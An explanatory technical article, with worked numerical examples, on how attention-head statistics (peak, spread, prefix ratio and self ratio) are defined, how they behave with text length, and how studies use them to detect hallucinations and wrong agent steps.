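# Attention-head statistics as signals of misprocessing in transformers: peak, spread, prefix ratio and self ratio

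## What is an attention head, and what counts as misprocessing?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which use attention heads to carry information from one token to another. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. At each token, every head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, using weights that sum to one. Anyone who can run the model can record these weights, and researchers have tried to use them as warning signs of errors. When a model makes up a date or picks the wrong tool, its heads may have put their attention on the wrong tokens or spread it thinly over many.

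### One row of attention

A transformer holds one vector for each token, called the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which draw on the hidden states of the current and all earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token alone. Heads are therefore the only way one token can affect another, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally. The heads and the feed-forward network both add their output to the hidden state rather than replacing it, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last token's final hidden state.

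The arithmetic inside a head goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed the transformer for machine translation. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much the attending token $i$ (the query token) takes from an earlier token $j$ (a key token), the head computes the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key and divides it by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in those vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

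$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

In this example, the prompt has three tokens, "Oslo had rain", and the answer so far has two, "It rained". The query token is "rained". The vectors have four entries, so the dot products are divided by 2. The dot products below are invented.

| Key token | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
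|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
| had | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| rain | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| It | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| rained | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 |

The exponentials add up to 14.83, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The head's output is a weighted sum: 0.50 times the value vector of "Oslo", plus 0.07 times that of "had", and so on down the column. A further matrix maps this sum back to the size of the hidden state. The weights are only the proportions in which the value vectors are combined. Some tokens, often the first in the sequence, receive large weights whatever their content. These are called attention sinks, and "Oslo" could be one of them.

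Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "rained", which comes last, can attend to all five tokens, but "It" cannot attend to "rained". Vaswani and colleagues enforce this with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax so that its weight becomes zero. The row for "It" therefore has four weights, and the row for "Oslo" has one, equal to 1. Every head has one such row, or attention distribution, for each token. Each row sums to 1, so later rows divide that total among more tokens.

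### Four numbers for a row

Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, summarise a head's attention with four statistics, which are easy to read off the example:

- The peak value is the largest single weight, here 0.50.
- The spread is the standard deviation of the weights, here about 0.16, and a larger value means more concentrated attention.
- The prefix ratio is the share of attention on everything before the current turn or answer, here 0.75.
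- The self ratio is the share on the current turn or answer itself, here 0.25.

Shuffling the five weights among the five tokens does not change the peak or the spread, but the prefix ratio can range from 0.32 to 0.87. The peak and spread therefore measure how sharp the attention is, and the two ratios measure its direction.

Kim and colleagues conclude from tests on tool-using agents that sharpness does little to distinguish right steps from wrong ones without information on where the attention goes. But in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) use a measure of sharpness alone to predict, with some success, whether answers are right. It therefore remains unclear which of the four statistics reveal errors, how reliably they do so, and whether sharpness is as uninformative as Kim and colleagues conclude.

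### From many rows to one answer

Llama-2-7B, an open model common in this literature, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. A 100-token answer therefore gives 102,400 rows, one for each head at each token, and four statistics per row make more than 400,000 numbers. Judging the answer takes far fewer numbers, so every study needs a rule for pooling rows. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) averages each head's value over a stretch of text. Ostmeier and colleagues average over a section, such as the question, the reasoning or the answer. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation.

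Whether an error is visible can depend on how a head's values are combined across tokens. Suppose one token in a 100-token answer is an invented date, and a head's prefix ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.25 at that token. The mean over the answer falls by only 0.005. The minimum shows the full drop, but it would also show an equally large drop at a token with no error.

Studies also differ on which row they assign to a token. The model generated "rained" using the row for "It", because the row for "rained" is computed only after that token is selected. Chuang and colleagues use the preceding row, while Volodichev and colleagues use the token's own row, which includes its attention to itself. The difference hardly matters over a long answer, but it can matter more for short ones, such as the trivia answers in Ostmeier and colleagues' data, which average seven to ten tokens.

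Researchers can record attention rows after a text is finished. They feed the text back in as input, run the model over it once and record the internals at the answer's tokens, a procedure known as teacher forcing. If the model generated the text itself, this reproduces the original rows, apart from rounding differences, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing earlier rows.

Teacher forcing also allows experiments that ordinary generation does not. Volodichev and colleagues have small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) read answers that other models wrote, which is useful when the writer is a proprietary system with hidden internals. The attention measured is the reader's, so if it separates good answers from bad ones, that is evidence about the text and only indirectly about the writer's processing. Kim and colleagues use teacher forcing to place the same agent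 step after two histories, a clean one and one in which GPT-4o-mini has rewritten an earlier turn to contain a mistake. Any change in a detector's accuracy must then come from the history. However, the model might never have taken that step after the history it was given.

### What studies label as an error

Misprocessing means any internal handling of the input that ends in an unsupported, wrong or task-defeating output. Studies label only the output, not the handling itself, and their standards vary. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest definition. It uses "misbehaviors" for any undesirable outputs or actions that depart from intended operation, including jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to produce harmful content. Most work on attention statistics uses one of three narrower labels.

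Chuang and colleagues study contextual hallucination, in which a model receives text containing the correct facts but makes claims that the text does not support. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents, then used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported passages. GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers to be correct. Human judgments agreed with GPT-4o's 97% of the time on 70 summaries, which is reassuring, but the check was small and did not cover question answering.

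A model's statement can be true even if its source doesn't support it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add to it. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and its source names Jane Austen. If the model answers "Charles Dickens", the hallucination is intrinsic. If it names Austen but adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", and the source doesn't give that date, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination even if the date is correct.

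Ostmeier and colleagues identify wrong answers by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, using exact match for most of their datasets. In their opening example, a parent asks whether a child of 24 kg can have a 500 mg aspirin tablet for a fever. The model recommends half a tablet and gets the dose arithmetic right. The answer is still dangerously wrong, because doctors avoid giving aspirin to feverish children due to its link to Reye's syndrome, but nothing in the parent's message contradicts it.

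**Wrong steps by an agent.** An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools and reacting to what they return. Kim and colleagues label individual steps as correct or incorrect by comparing them with the task's known solution. A step can be incorrect without containing a false statement, for instance when the agent looks up something it already has. When an earlier step was wrong, the correct step may contradict the history, which Kim and colleagues call a repair turn.

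There is no reason to expect one attention pattern to mark all of these. Low attention to the source is a plausible symptom of an unsupported claim. A trivia question comes with no source, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and the prefix ratio is much less informative. In an agent's history, the prefix may contain the mistake, and heavy attention to it could accompany either copying the mistake or correcting it. The labels can also conflict, since a faithful summary of an inaccurate article is fully supported but false. Kim and colleagues found a reversal of this sort in detectors trained on hidden states, which did no better than chance, and in some cases worse, when fluent continuations of an error were compared with repair turns.

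### How a detector is built and scored

The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. Chuang and colleagues' probe has one feature per head, the averaged share of attention that goes to the context, so for Llama-2-7B the input is a vector $\bar{v}$ of 1,024 numbers. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

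$$P(\text{supported}) = \sigma(w^\top \bar{v} + b)$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best fit a set of labelled examples. These values are specific to the model that supplied the examples. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the same feature, head by head, for a hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The correlation was 0.04. Heads in the same position, such as head 13 of layer 30, have no particular relationship across the two models.

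With so many features, a probe can memorise its training data, so only its score on held-out examples is informative. Chuang and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states from the 28th layer, using labelled summaries. The probes separated the training examples perfectly but scored 0.833 on held-out ones. Agent data are even scarcer. GTA, one of Kim and colleagues' two benchmarks, yields 183 tasks for training and 46 for testing, so they apply a strong penalty on large weights to reduce memorisation.

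AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random sound one. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound ones 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score sound answers higher than hallucinated ones.

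A deployed detector needs a threshold, and F1 measures its performance at that threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that are flagged). Flagging everything above 0.55 gives a precision of 1, a recall of two thirds and an F1 of 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 also flags a sound answer, which reduces F1 to 0.67 but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Volodichev and colleagues therefore set the threshold on a separate validation set before using the test data.

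Expected calibration error measures how well a detector's scores work as probabilities. If only 70% of the steps that a detector rates at 0.9 are correct, the gap in that group is 0.2, and the calibration error averages these gaps across groups. A detector that ranks well can still have a large calibration error. On ToolBench, Kim and colleagues' other benchmark, their detector ranked better than the lookback features of Chuang and colleagues (AUROC of 0.81 versus 0.73) but was less well calibrated (calibration error of 0.22 versus 0.17).

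None of these scores shows which features of the data a detector relies on. HaluBench is a set of answers labelled by whether the context supports them. Volodichev and colleagues gave a simple word-frequency classifier only the answers, without the context, the question or any model internals, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84. They filtered the data before going further. On a similar unfiltered set, an attention-based detector could score highly by responding to the wording of the answers.

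## What do the peak and the spread of attention measure?

Besides the peak and the spread, studies measure how sharp a row of attention is by its entropy or its effective support, which expresses concentration as a number of tokens. Several of these measures are interchangeable for rows of equal length, but they react differently to longer texts. Some change when a head has more tokens available, even if it keeps focusing on the same one.

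### Five measures of concentration

Suppose a query token can attend to $n$ tokens and a head gives them the weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The row for "rained" in the earlier example had the weights 0.50, 0.18, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.07.

| Measure | Formula | "rained" row | Equal weights | All weight on one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | $\max_j p_j$ | 0.50 | $1/n$ | 1 |
| Standard deviation (spread) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p_j - \frac{1}{n})^2}$ | 0.16 | 0 | $\sqrt{n-1}/n$ |
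| Shannon entropy | $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$ | 1.33 | $\ln n$ | 0 |
| 2-Rényi entropy | $-\ln \sum_j p_j^2$ | 1.12 | $\ln n$ | 0 |
| Effective support | $1/\sum_j p_j^2$ | 3.08 | $n$ | 1 |

Effective support is the easiest of these to interpret. A row split evenly over $k$ tokens has an effective support of $k$, so the "rained" row is about as concentrated as an even split over three tokens. The 2-Rényi entropy is the logarithm of effective support. Shannon entropy is more familiar and has the same extremes, but small weights affect it more.

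The word "spread" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Kim and colleagues use it for the standard deviation, which is high when attention is concentrated, while Ostmeier and colleagues use it for what entropy measures, which is high when attention is diffuse.

### When the measures agree

The standard deviation looks unrelated to entropy, but it depends on the same sum of squares as the 2-Rényi entropy. The weights sum to 1, so their mean is always $1/n$, and the variance is

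$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \left(p_j - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_j p_j^2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_j p_j + \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_j p_j^2 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For the "rained" row, the squares add up to 0.325. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 5 gives 0.025, whose square root is 0.16. (Some software divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which changes the value but not the ranking of rows of equal length.)

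At a fixed $n$, only the sum of squares can vary. When it rises, the standard deviation rises and both the 2-Rényi entropy and the effective support fall, so all three measures rank rows of equal length in the same order of concentration. Ostmeier and colleagues compute one minus the sum of squares, which also gives this order. They chose it for its link to how stable a head's attention is during training.

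The peak and Shannon entropy can produce different orders. Here are three rows of ten tokens, with zeros standing for negligible weights:

| Weights | Peak | Standard deviation | Effective support | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 once, 0.05 nine times | 0.55 | 0.15 | 3.08 | 1.68 |
| 0.50 twice, 0 eight times | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 four times, 0 six times | 0.25 | 0.12 | 4.00 | 1.39 |

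The first row is the most concentrated by peak, the second most by standard deviation, and the least by Shannon entropy. The rankings differ because of the row's nine small weights, which contribute 1.35 of its 1.68 nats of Shannon entropy (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) but add only 0.02 to its sum of squares. The peak does not include them.

The peak limits the possible values of the spread. If the peak is $M$, the sum of squares lies between $M^2$ and $M$, so the effective support lies between $1/M$ and $1/M^2$. A peak of 0.91 leaves a range of only 1.1 to 1.2 tokens, whereas a peak of 0.3 allows anything from 3.3 to 11.1. At a fixed length, the peak and the standard deviation are therefore close to redundant for a head that nearly always focuses on one token. For heads with moderate peaks, each can provide information that the other doesn't.

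### The effect of length

The variance formula contains $n$ as well as the weights, so the standard deviation depends on how many tokens are visible. Suppose a head puts 0.91 of its attention on one token and divides the remaining 0.09 equally among the others:

| Measure | 10 visible tokens | 1,000 visible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.029 |
| Effective support | 1.21 | 1.21 |
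| Shannon entropy | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Shannon entropy divided by $\ln n$ | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The head is equally focused in both cases, but its standard deviation falls by a factor of nine. In long texts the standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt{S/n}$, where $S$ is the sum of squares, so it shrinks as $n$ grows even if $S$ stays the same. With 1,000 visible tokens, a head that puts all its attention on one of them has a standard deviation of 0.032, which is lower than the 0.16 of the much more diffuse "rained" row.

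This matters within a single answer, because $n$ increases by one with every token. In Ostmeier and colleagues' data, a TriviaQA question takes about 25 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. If the head above began with 25 visible tokens and the model then wrote 100 more, its standard deviation would drop from 0.18 to 0.08 with no change in focus. The minimum over the answer would then be the value at the last token. The standard deviation would differ even more between datasets. HotpotQA questions come with long passages and average 1,245 tokens for the same model, which would give a standard deviation of 0.026.

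Kim and colleagues use the plain standard deviation on agent histories of up to eight turns. They rescale every feature to a common mean and variance before training the probe, but they use the same rescaling for short and long histories, so it doesn't remove the effect of length. Their spread feature may therefore partly reflect how far the agent has got in its task. Anyone who records $n$ can undo the effect for a single row, since the sum of squares equals $n$ times the variance plus $1/n$. This doesn't work once rows of different lengths have been averaged.

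A common adjustment is to divide entropy by $\ln n$, its highest possible value. The result, normalised entropy, runs from 0 to 1, and Volodichev and colleagues use it to compare rows at different positions. This works for a head with even attention, which scores 1 at any length, but it overcorrects for the focused head in the table. As the text gets longer, that head's raw entropy rises because the same 0.09 of attention is divided among more tokens, but its normalised entropy falls towards 0.09.

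No measure here is independent of length for every kind of head. A head that divides its attention evenly among ten tokens has a normalised entropy of 1 if those are the only tokens it can see, and 0.33 if it can see 1,000. It is sharper in the second case if "sharp" means more selective, but not if it means combining fewer tokens, since its effective support is 10 both times. For a head that attends evenly to every token it can see, normalised entropy stays at 1, while effective support grows from 10 to 1,000.

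Some recent work doesn't adjust for sentence length. In *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, AlMarri (2026) trained a classifier to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones. It used four averages for each head of BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, including the mean peak and the mean unnormalised Shannon entropy. The training sentences had between 4 and 47 tokens, so the maximum possible entropy ranged from 1.39 to 3.85. On sentences from unfamiliar sources, the classifier scored 0.51 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while BERT itself scored 0.55 after training on the task. When AlMarri gave a classifier only the sentence length, it labelled every sentence acceptable, so length alone doesn't explain the result, though it could still distort individual features.

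### Early measures in translation models and BERT

These summaries are older than today's language models. Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, worked with recurrent translation systems, which process a sentence word by word and use attention to link each output word to the source. They assumed that a system translating confidently would draw on one or two source words at a time, and they penalised high entropy as "absentmindedness". They tested this by having Latvian speakers compare the output of two systems on 200 sentences. The rank correlation between the penalty and the speakers' judgments, on a scale from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in agreement), was 0.12 for translation into Latvian and −0.20 for translation into English, so in translation into English the output with sharper attention was slightly more often the worse one.

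Rikters and Fishel found that the score could penalise good translations that didn't follow the source word by word. Sharp attention could also be misleading. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (2018) reports that some outputs scored particularly high because each word attended to a single source word, and it adds a penalty for translations that copy large parts of the source.

Later studies used the same measures to describe heads rather than to catch errors. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, defined a head's "confidence" as its average peak, leaving out the weight on the end-of-sentence symbol. In their translation models, every head that specialised in the neighbouring word had a confidence above 0.8. Confident heads also tended to contribute most to the output, but the most important head in the first layer had a low average peak, even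 though it had the clear function of attending to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of sentences with at least one uncommon word. A head can therefore select the same kind of token consistently without a high peak.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured the average entropy of BERT's 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, typically put no more than 10% of their attention on any one word. Attention from the special token at the start of the text was also very broad in the last layer, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even split over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training, which used that token to judge whether the second half of a text followed the first. Broad attention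 was appropriate for that task because it required information from the whole text.

Length was less of a problem in this work because BERT has no causal mask, so every row in a segment covers the same number of tokens, and because most segments were close to the 128-token limit. In a model that generates text, rows cover different numbers of tokens and inputs vary more in length.

### Averaging over an answer

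Voita and colleagues and Clark and colleagues averaged over many sentences, which is a reasonable way to describe what a head usually does. Within a single answer, the average can hide one bad token, as with the invented date earlier, and can even make the faulty answer look sharper. Suppose a head has a peak of 0.90 at all 100 tokens of one answer. In another answer, its peak is 0.91 at 99 tokens and 0.05 at an invented name. The second answer has the higher mean, 0.901, even though it contains the only token where the head's attention is diffuse.

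Averaging over an answer hides a single diffuse token more when the measure is the peak than when it is effective support. The peak can't exceed 1, so one token can change the mean of a 100-token answer by at most 0.01. Effective support can be as large as the number of visible tokens. If 99 rows have an effective support of 1.2 and the last is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the mean is 11.2. This makes the diffuse token obvious, but that token then determines almost the entire mean, whether or not it is related to an error.

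Measures based on the sum of squares order single rows by diffuseness in the same way, but they can also order answers differently once they are averaged over rows. For example, one two-token answer might have rows with effective supports of 2 and 50, and another might have rows with 5 and 5. The mean effective support is 26 for the first and 5 for the second, so the first seems more diffuse. Averaging one minus the sum of squares, as Ostmeier and colleagues do, gives 0.74 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so the second seems more diffuse.

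Ostmeier and colleagues compared probes that used the mean, the maximum (the most diffuse token) and the minimum of their feature over tokens, for two models on three datasets. The mean was best or tied for best in all six comparisons, and the maximum was within 0.02 AUROC of it in five. The exception was Qwen3-8B on medical multiple-choice questions, where the mean reached 0.95, the maximum 0.87 and the minimum 0.73. This is decent evidence for averaging over short answers. Answers averaged at most 11 tokens in five of the six cases and 48 in the other, so the comparison provides little evidence about an isolated error in a long summary.

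## What do the prefix ratio and the self ratio measure?

The peak and the spread ignore position, so researchers find where a head's attention goes by dividing the visible text into groups of tokens and adding up the weights on each group. Kim and colleagues' prefix ratio and self ratio are two such sums.

### Two sums over one row

Let $C$ be the tokens before the current turn or answer, and $A$ the tokens of the turn or answer that the query token can see, including itself. Then

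$$\text{prefix ratio} = \sum_{j \in C} p_j, \qquad \text{self ratio} = \sum_{j \in A} p_j$$

For the "rained" row, they come to 0.75 and 0.25. Every visible token belongs to one group or the other and the weights sum to 1, so the self ratio is always one minus the prefix ratio. A linear probe gains no information from having both. If $r$ is the prefix ratio and the probe gives the two features the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, then

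$$w_1 r + w_2 (1 - r) + b = (w_1 - w_2)\, r + (w_2 + b)$$

A probe that uses both ratios can be rewritten as one that uses only the prefix ratio, because the two ratios sum to 1. The same holds after averaging over an answer, since the averages also sum to 1. Volodichev and colleagues' software uses this by adding up the weights on the prompt and subtracting the total from 1 to get the answer's share.

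Kim and colleagues give their probe both ratios. Their definitions imply that the two sum to 1, though they don't state this, because the input consists of the prefix followed by the turn under evaluation. The exception would be if the code leaves some tokens, such as the markers between turns, out of both groups. They retrained the probe with every combination of the four statistics, always alongside a score computed from hidden states. On ToolBench, the AUROC was 0.822 with either ratio as the only attention statistic, which is consistent with the two summing to 1.

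Once the features have been rescaled to a common mean and variance, the prefix ratio is exactly the negative of the self ratio, so the two probes are the same except for reversed signs and must score the same. Kim and colleagues present the ratios as two informative statistics, but together they give only one finding about direction. The full set of four statistics, which scored 0.824, therefore contains only three independent numbers per head.

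Including both ratios can still change a probe slightly, because training penalises the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 2 on the prefix ratio adds 4 to that sum. Weights of 1 on the prefix ratio and −1 on the self ratio have the same effect on the output but add only 2. Including both ratios therefore reduces the penalty for relying on direction, which matters most when the penalty is strong, like the one Kim and colleagues use.

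The ratios are no longer redundant if the two groups don't cover the whole row. For example, if an analyst treats "Oslo" as an attention sink and leaves it out of both groups, both ratios are 0.25. The omitted weight is half the total in this row but can vary from one row to the next, so neither ratio determines the other.

### Shares and averages per token

The lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues also compares attention to the context with attention to the model's own words, but it first divides each sum by the number of tokens in the group. With $N$ context tokens, $t$ visible answer tokens and a prefix ratio of $r$,

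$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{r/N}{r/N + (1-r)/t}$$

For the "rained" row, the average weight is 0.25 per prompt token and 0.125 per answer token, which gives a lookback ratio of 0.67.

The prefix ratio and the lookback ratio can differ widely for the same head. If a head attends evenly to 900 context tokens and 100 answer tokens, its prefix ratio is 0.9 because nine tenths of the tokens are context. Its lookback ratio is 0.5 because the average context token gets as much attention as the average answer token. A prefix ratio of 0.9 therefore doesn't by itself show that the head favours the context.

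The prefix ratio of such a head drifts as the answer gets longer. The table shows the ratio for this head and for a second head that always keeps 0.9 of its attention on the context, as a head fixed on the first token of the prompt might. The context has 900 tokens throughout.

| Answer tokens visible | Even head: prefix ratio | Even head: lookback ratio | Fixed-share head: prefix ratio | Fixed-share head: lookback ratio |
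|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 900 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Dividing by the number of tokens removes the drift for the first head but creates one for the second. The second head's 0.1 of attention on the answer falls on a single token at first, so the average per answer token starts very high and then declines. Which statistic is steadier therefore varies across the heads in a model. A head that always attends to the preceding token is unsteady on both measures. Its prefix ratio is 1 at the first answer token, because the preceding token belongs to the prompt, and 0 from the second token on.

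Drift also affects averages over whole answers. For the even head, the mean prefix ratio is 0.95 over a 100-token answer and 0.86 over a 300-token answer. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, so part of the accuracy of a detector that uses the prefix ratio could come from answer length.

In an agent's history, the prefix ratio usually drifts upward instead, because the prefix gets longer with every turn while the current turn starts from zero. At the end of a 100-token turn, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a prefix ratio of 0.75 if 300 tokens came before and 0.97 if 3,000 did. Kim and colleagues largely avoid this problem when they compare clean and contaminated histories, since the two versions differ in a single rewritten turn, but not when they compare correct and incorrect steps from different points in a task.

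For a single row, anyone who knows the two lengths can convert one statistic into the other:

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{\text{lookback ratio}}{1 - \text{lookback ratio}} \times \frac{N}{t}$$

With 900 context tokens and 100 answer tokens, a lookback ratio of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 900/100 = 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a prefix ratio of 0.9. The conversion fails for averages over rows, because $t$ changes from row to row. Chuang and colleagues average the lookback ratio over a stretch of text, so their features don't determine the prefix ratio.

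The start of an answer needs special treatment. The row that Chuang and colleagues use for the first answer token contains no answer tokens, so the formula divides zero by zero. In the row that Volodichev and colleagues use, the average over answer tokens is just the first token's weight on itself.

### One name for several quantities

Researchers also use "lookback" and "self-attention" for other quantities. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a lookback ratio as the share of a token's attention that goes to all previous tokens. The table gives the main variants and their values for the "rained" row.

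| Quantity | Name | Used by | "rained" row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share on everything before the turn or answer | prefix ratio, prompt mass | Kim and colleagues; Volodichev and colleagues | 0.75 |
| Share on the turn or answer itself | self ratio, response mass | Kim and colleagues; Volodichev and colleagues | 0.25 |
| Mean weight per context token, relative to the mean per answer token | lookback ratio | Chuang and colleagues; Volodichev and colleagues | 0.67 |
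| Mean weight per instruction token | attention to the system prompt | Bar-Shalom and colleagues | 0.25, if the whole prompt is an instruction |
| Share on all earlier tokens | lookback ratio | Wang and colleagues | 0.82 |
| Weight on the immediately preceding token | previous-token weight | Volodichev and colleagues | 0.07 |
| Weight of the token on itself | self-attention; its logarithm is the log-diagonal | Bar-Shalom and colleagues; Volodichev and colleagues | 0.18 |

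The two lookback ratios measure different things, so their results can't be pooled. Under a causal mask, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the ratio of Wang and colleagues is one minus the token's weight on itself. They interpret a low value as a possible sign that the model makes too little use of the context, but a head that attends only to the model's own previous words scores 1, the same as a head that attends only to the source. If "rained" put all its attention on "It", this ratio would be 1, while the prefix ratio and the lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues would both be 0.

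"Self" is ambiguous too, because the self ratio covers the whole current turn, whereas the self-attention of Bar-Shalom and colleagues is a single weight, that of a token on itself. The detector LLM-Check also uses these single weights, through the log-determinant of a head's attention matrix. Under a causal mask, the matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' weights on themselves, and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. LLM-Check averages these logarithms over all tokens, including the prompt. Volodichev and colleagues average over the answer only, so that a long prompt can't dominate, and they acknowledge that this makes it a different feature whose accuracy they haven't compared with the original.

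The previous-token weight comes from another detector, RAUQ. Volodichev and colleagues set it to zero at the first answer token, since no answer token precedes it. A head therefore gets a zero there even if it attends strongly to the last prompt token.

When a head attends more to the context, the prefix ratio and Chuang and colleagues' lookback ratio rise and the self ratio falls. The sign of a probe's weight also depends on which class is labeled positive. Chuang and colleagues' probe estimates the probability that a passage is supported, so a head that attends more to the context in supported passages tends to get a positive weight. Bar-Shalom and colleagues count hallucinated tokens as the positive class, so a linear probe trained on their labels would tend to give the same head a negative weight. In their jailbreak experiments, they also negate the mean attention weight per instruction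 token, so that weaker attention to the instructions produces a higher alarm score. Wang and colleagues use the name "sharpness" for entropy, which is highest when attention is diffuse.

### What the ratios leave out

The share of attention on a group of tokens does not show which token in the group received it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe a case in which Llama-2-7B had to write an overview of The Lark, a restaurant in Santa Barbara, from a structured record. The record lists the restaurant as closed on Mondays and closing at 21:00 on Sundays, but the model wrote that it opens Monday through Sunday from 17:00 to 22:00. Suppose a head has a prefix ratio of 0.8 at the word "Sunday". That attention could be on Sunday's opening hours, on a customer's praise for the Brussels sprouts, or on the instruction not to make up information. The lookback ratio would also be the same in all three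 cases.

This limits how far the ratios can support explanations of why a detector works. Kim and colleagues suggest that correct repair turns differ from turns that continue an error in whether attention reaches task-relevant context. The prefix of a contaminated history contains both the relevant tool outputs and the mistaken turn, and the prefix ratio combines attention to both. Testing the suggestion would require summing the attention to each separately.

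The boundary between the groups is also the analyst's choice. Kim and colleagues put it at the start of the current turn, so the prefix includes the task description, the tool outputs and everything the agent itself wrote in earlier turns. The current turn consists of a thought and a tool call. Suppose that at one token of the tool call a head gives 0.20 of its attention to the task description, 0.15 to the agent's earlier turns, 0.25 to tool outputs, 0.30 to the current thought and 0.10 to the tool call so far. Three reasonable definitions of "context" give three different shares:

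| What counts as context | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Only text that the agent did not write | 0.45 |
| Everything before the current turn | 0.60 |
| Everything before the tool call, including the current thought | 0.90 |

The first definition is suited to checking whether a step relies on outside information. Even then, attention to the current thought can reflect indirect use of that information. For example, the thought may repeat a value from a tool output, and the tool call may then copy the value from the thought.

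The choice matters even more for models that write long reasoning before they answer. For example, a model might receive a 500-token prompt and write 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer. At the last answer token, a head that attends equally to every token has a prefix ratio of 0.20 if the reasoning counts as the model's own output and 0.98 if it counts as context, so two studies could report different values for the same head and text.

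A long system prompt in the prefix causes a similar problem, because attention to its standing instructions counts as attention to the source document. Bar-Shalom and colleagues do the opposite in their jailbreak baseline and measure only attention to the instruction tokens, which can include the system prompt.

Storing a separate sum for each part of the text means the boundary doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The five sums in the agent example give all three shares in the table and, combined with the lengths of the parts, each row's lookback ratio. Because the five sums add up to 1, they provide four independent numbers per head, while the prefix ratio and the self ratio together provide one.

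## Does a large attention weight mean that information was read?

The four statistics count every unit of attention weight equally. But a head's effect on the hidden state also depends on the value vectors it combines, and some are so small that a token can receive most of the weight and contribute almost nothing. Many heads put much of their attention on such a token, usually the first in the text. Their attention rows look sharp even when the heads add very little to the hidden state.

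### Weight and contribution

Suppose a head can see two tokens, a start-of-text marker and "rain", whose value vectors have two entries each:

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| rain | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.30) | 0.30 |

The head's output is the sum of the two products, (0.09, 0.30). "Rain" has a ninth of the marker's weight but contributes more than three times as much to the output. If the marker's weight rises to 0.99, the peak is higher, but the output becomes (0.099, 0.03), about a third as long as before, so the head has less effect.

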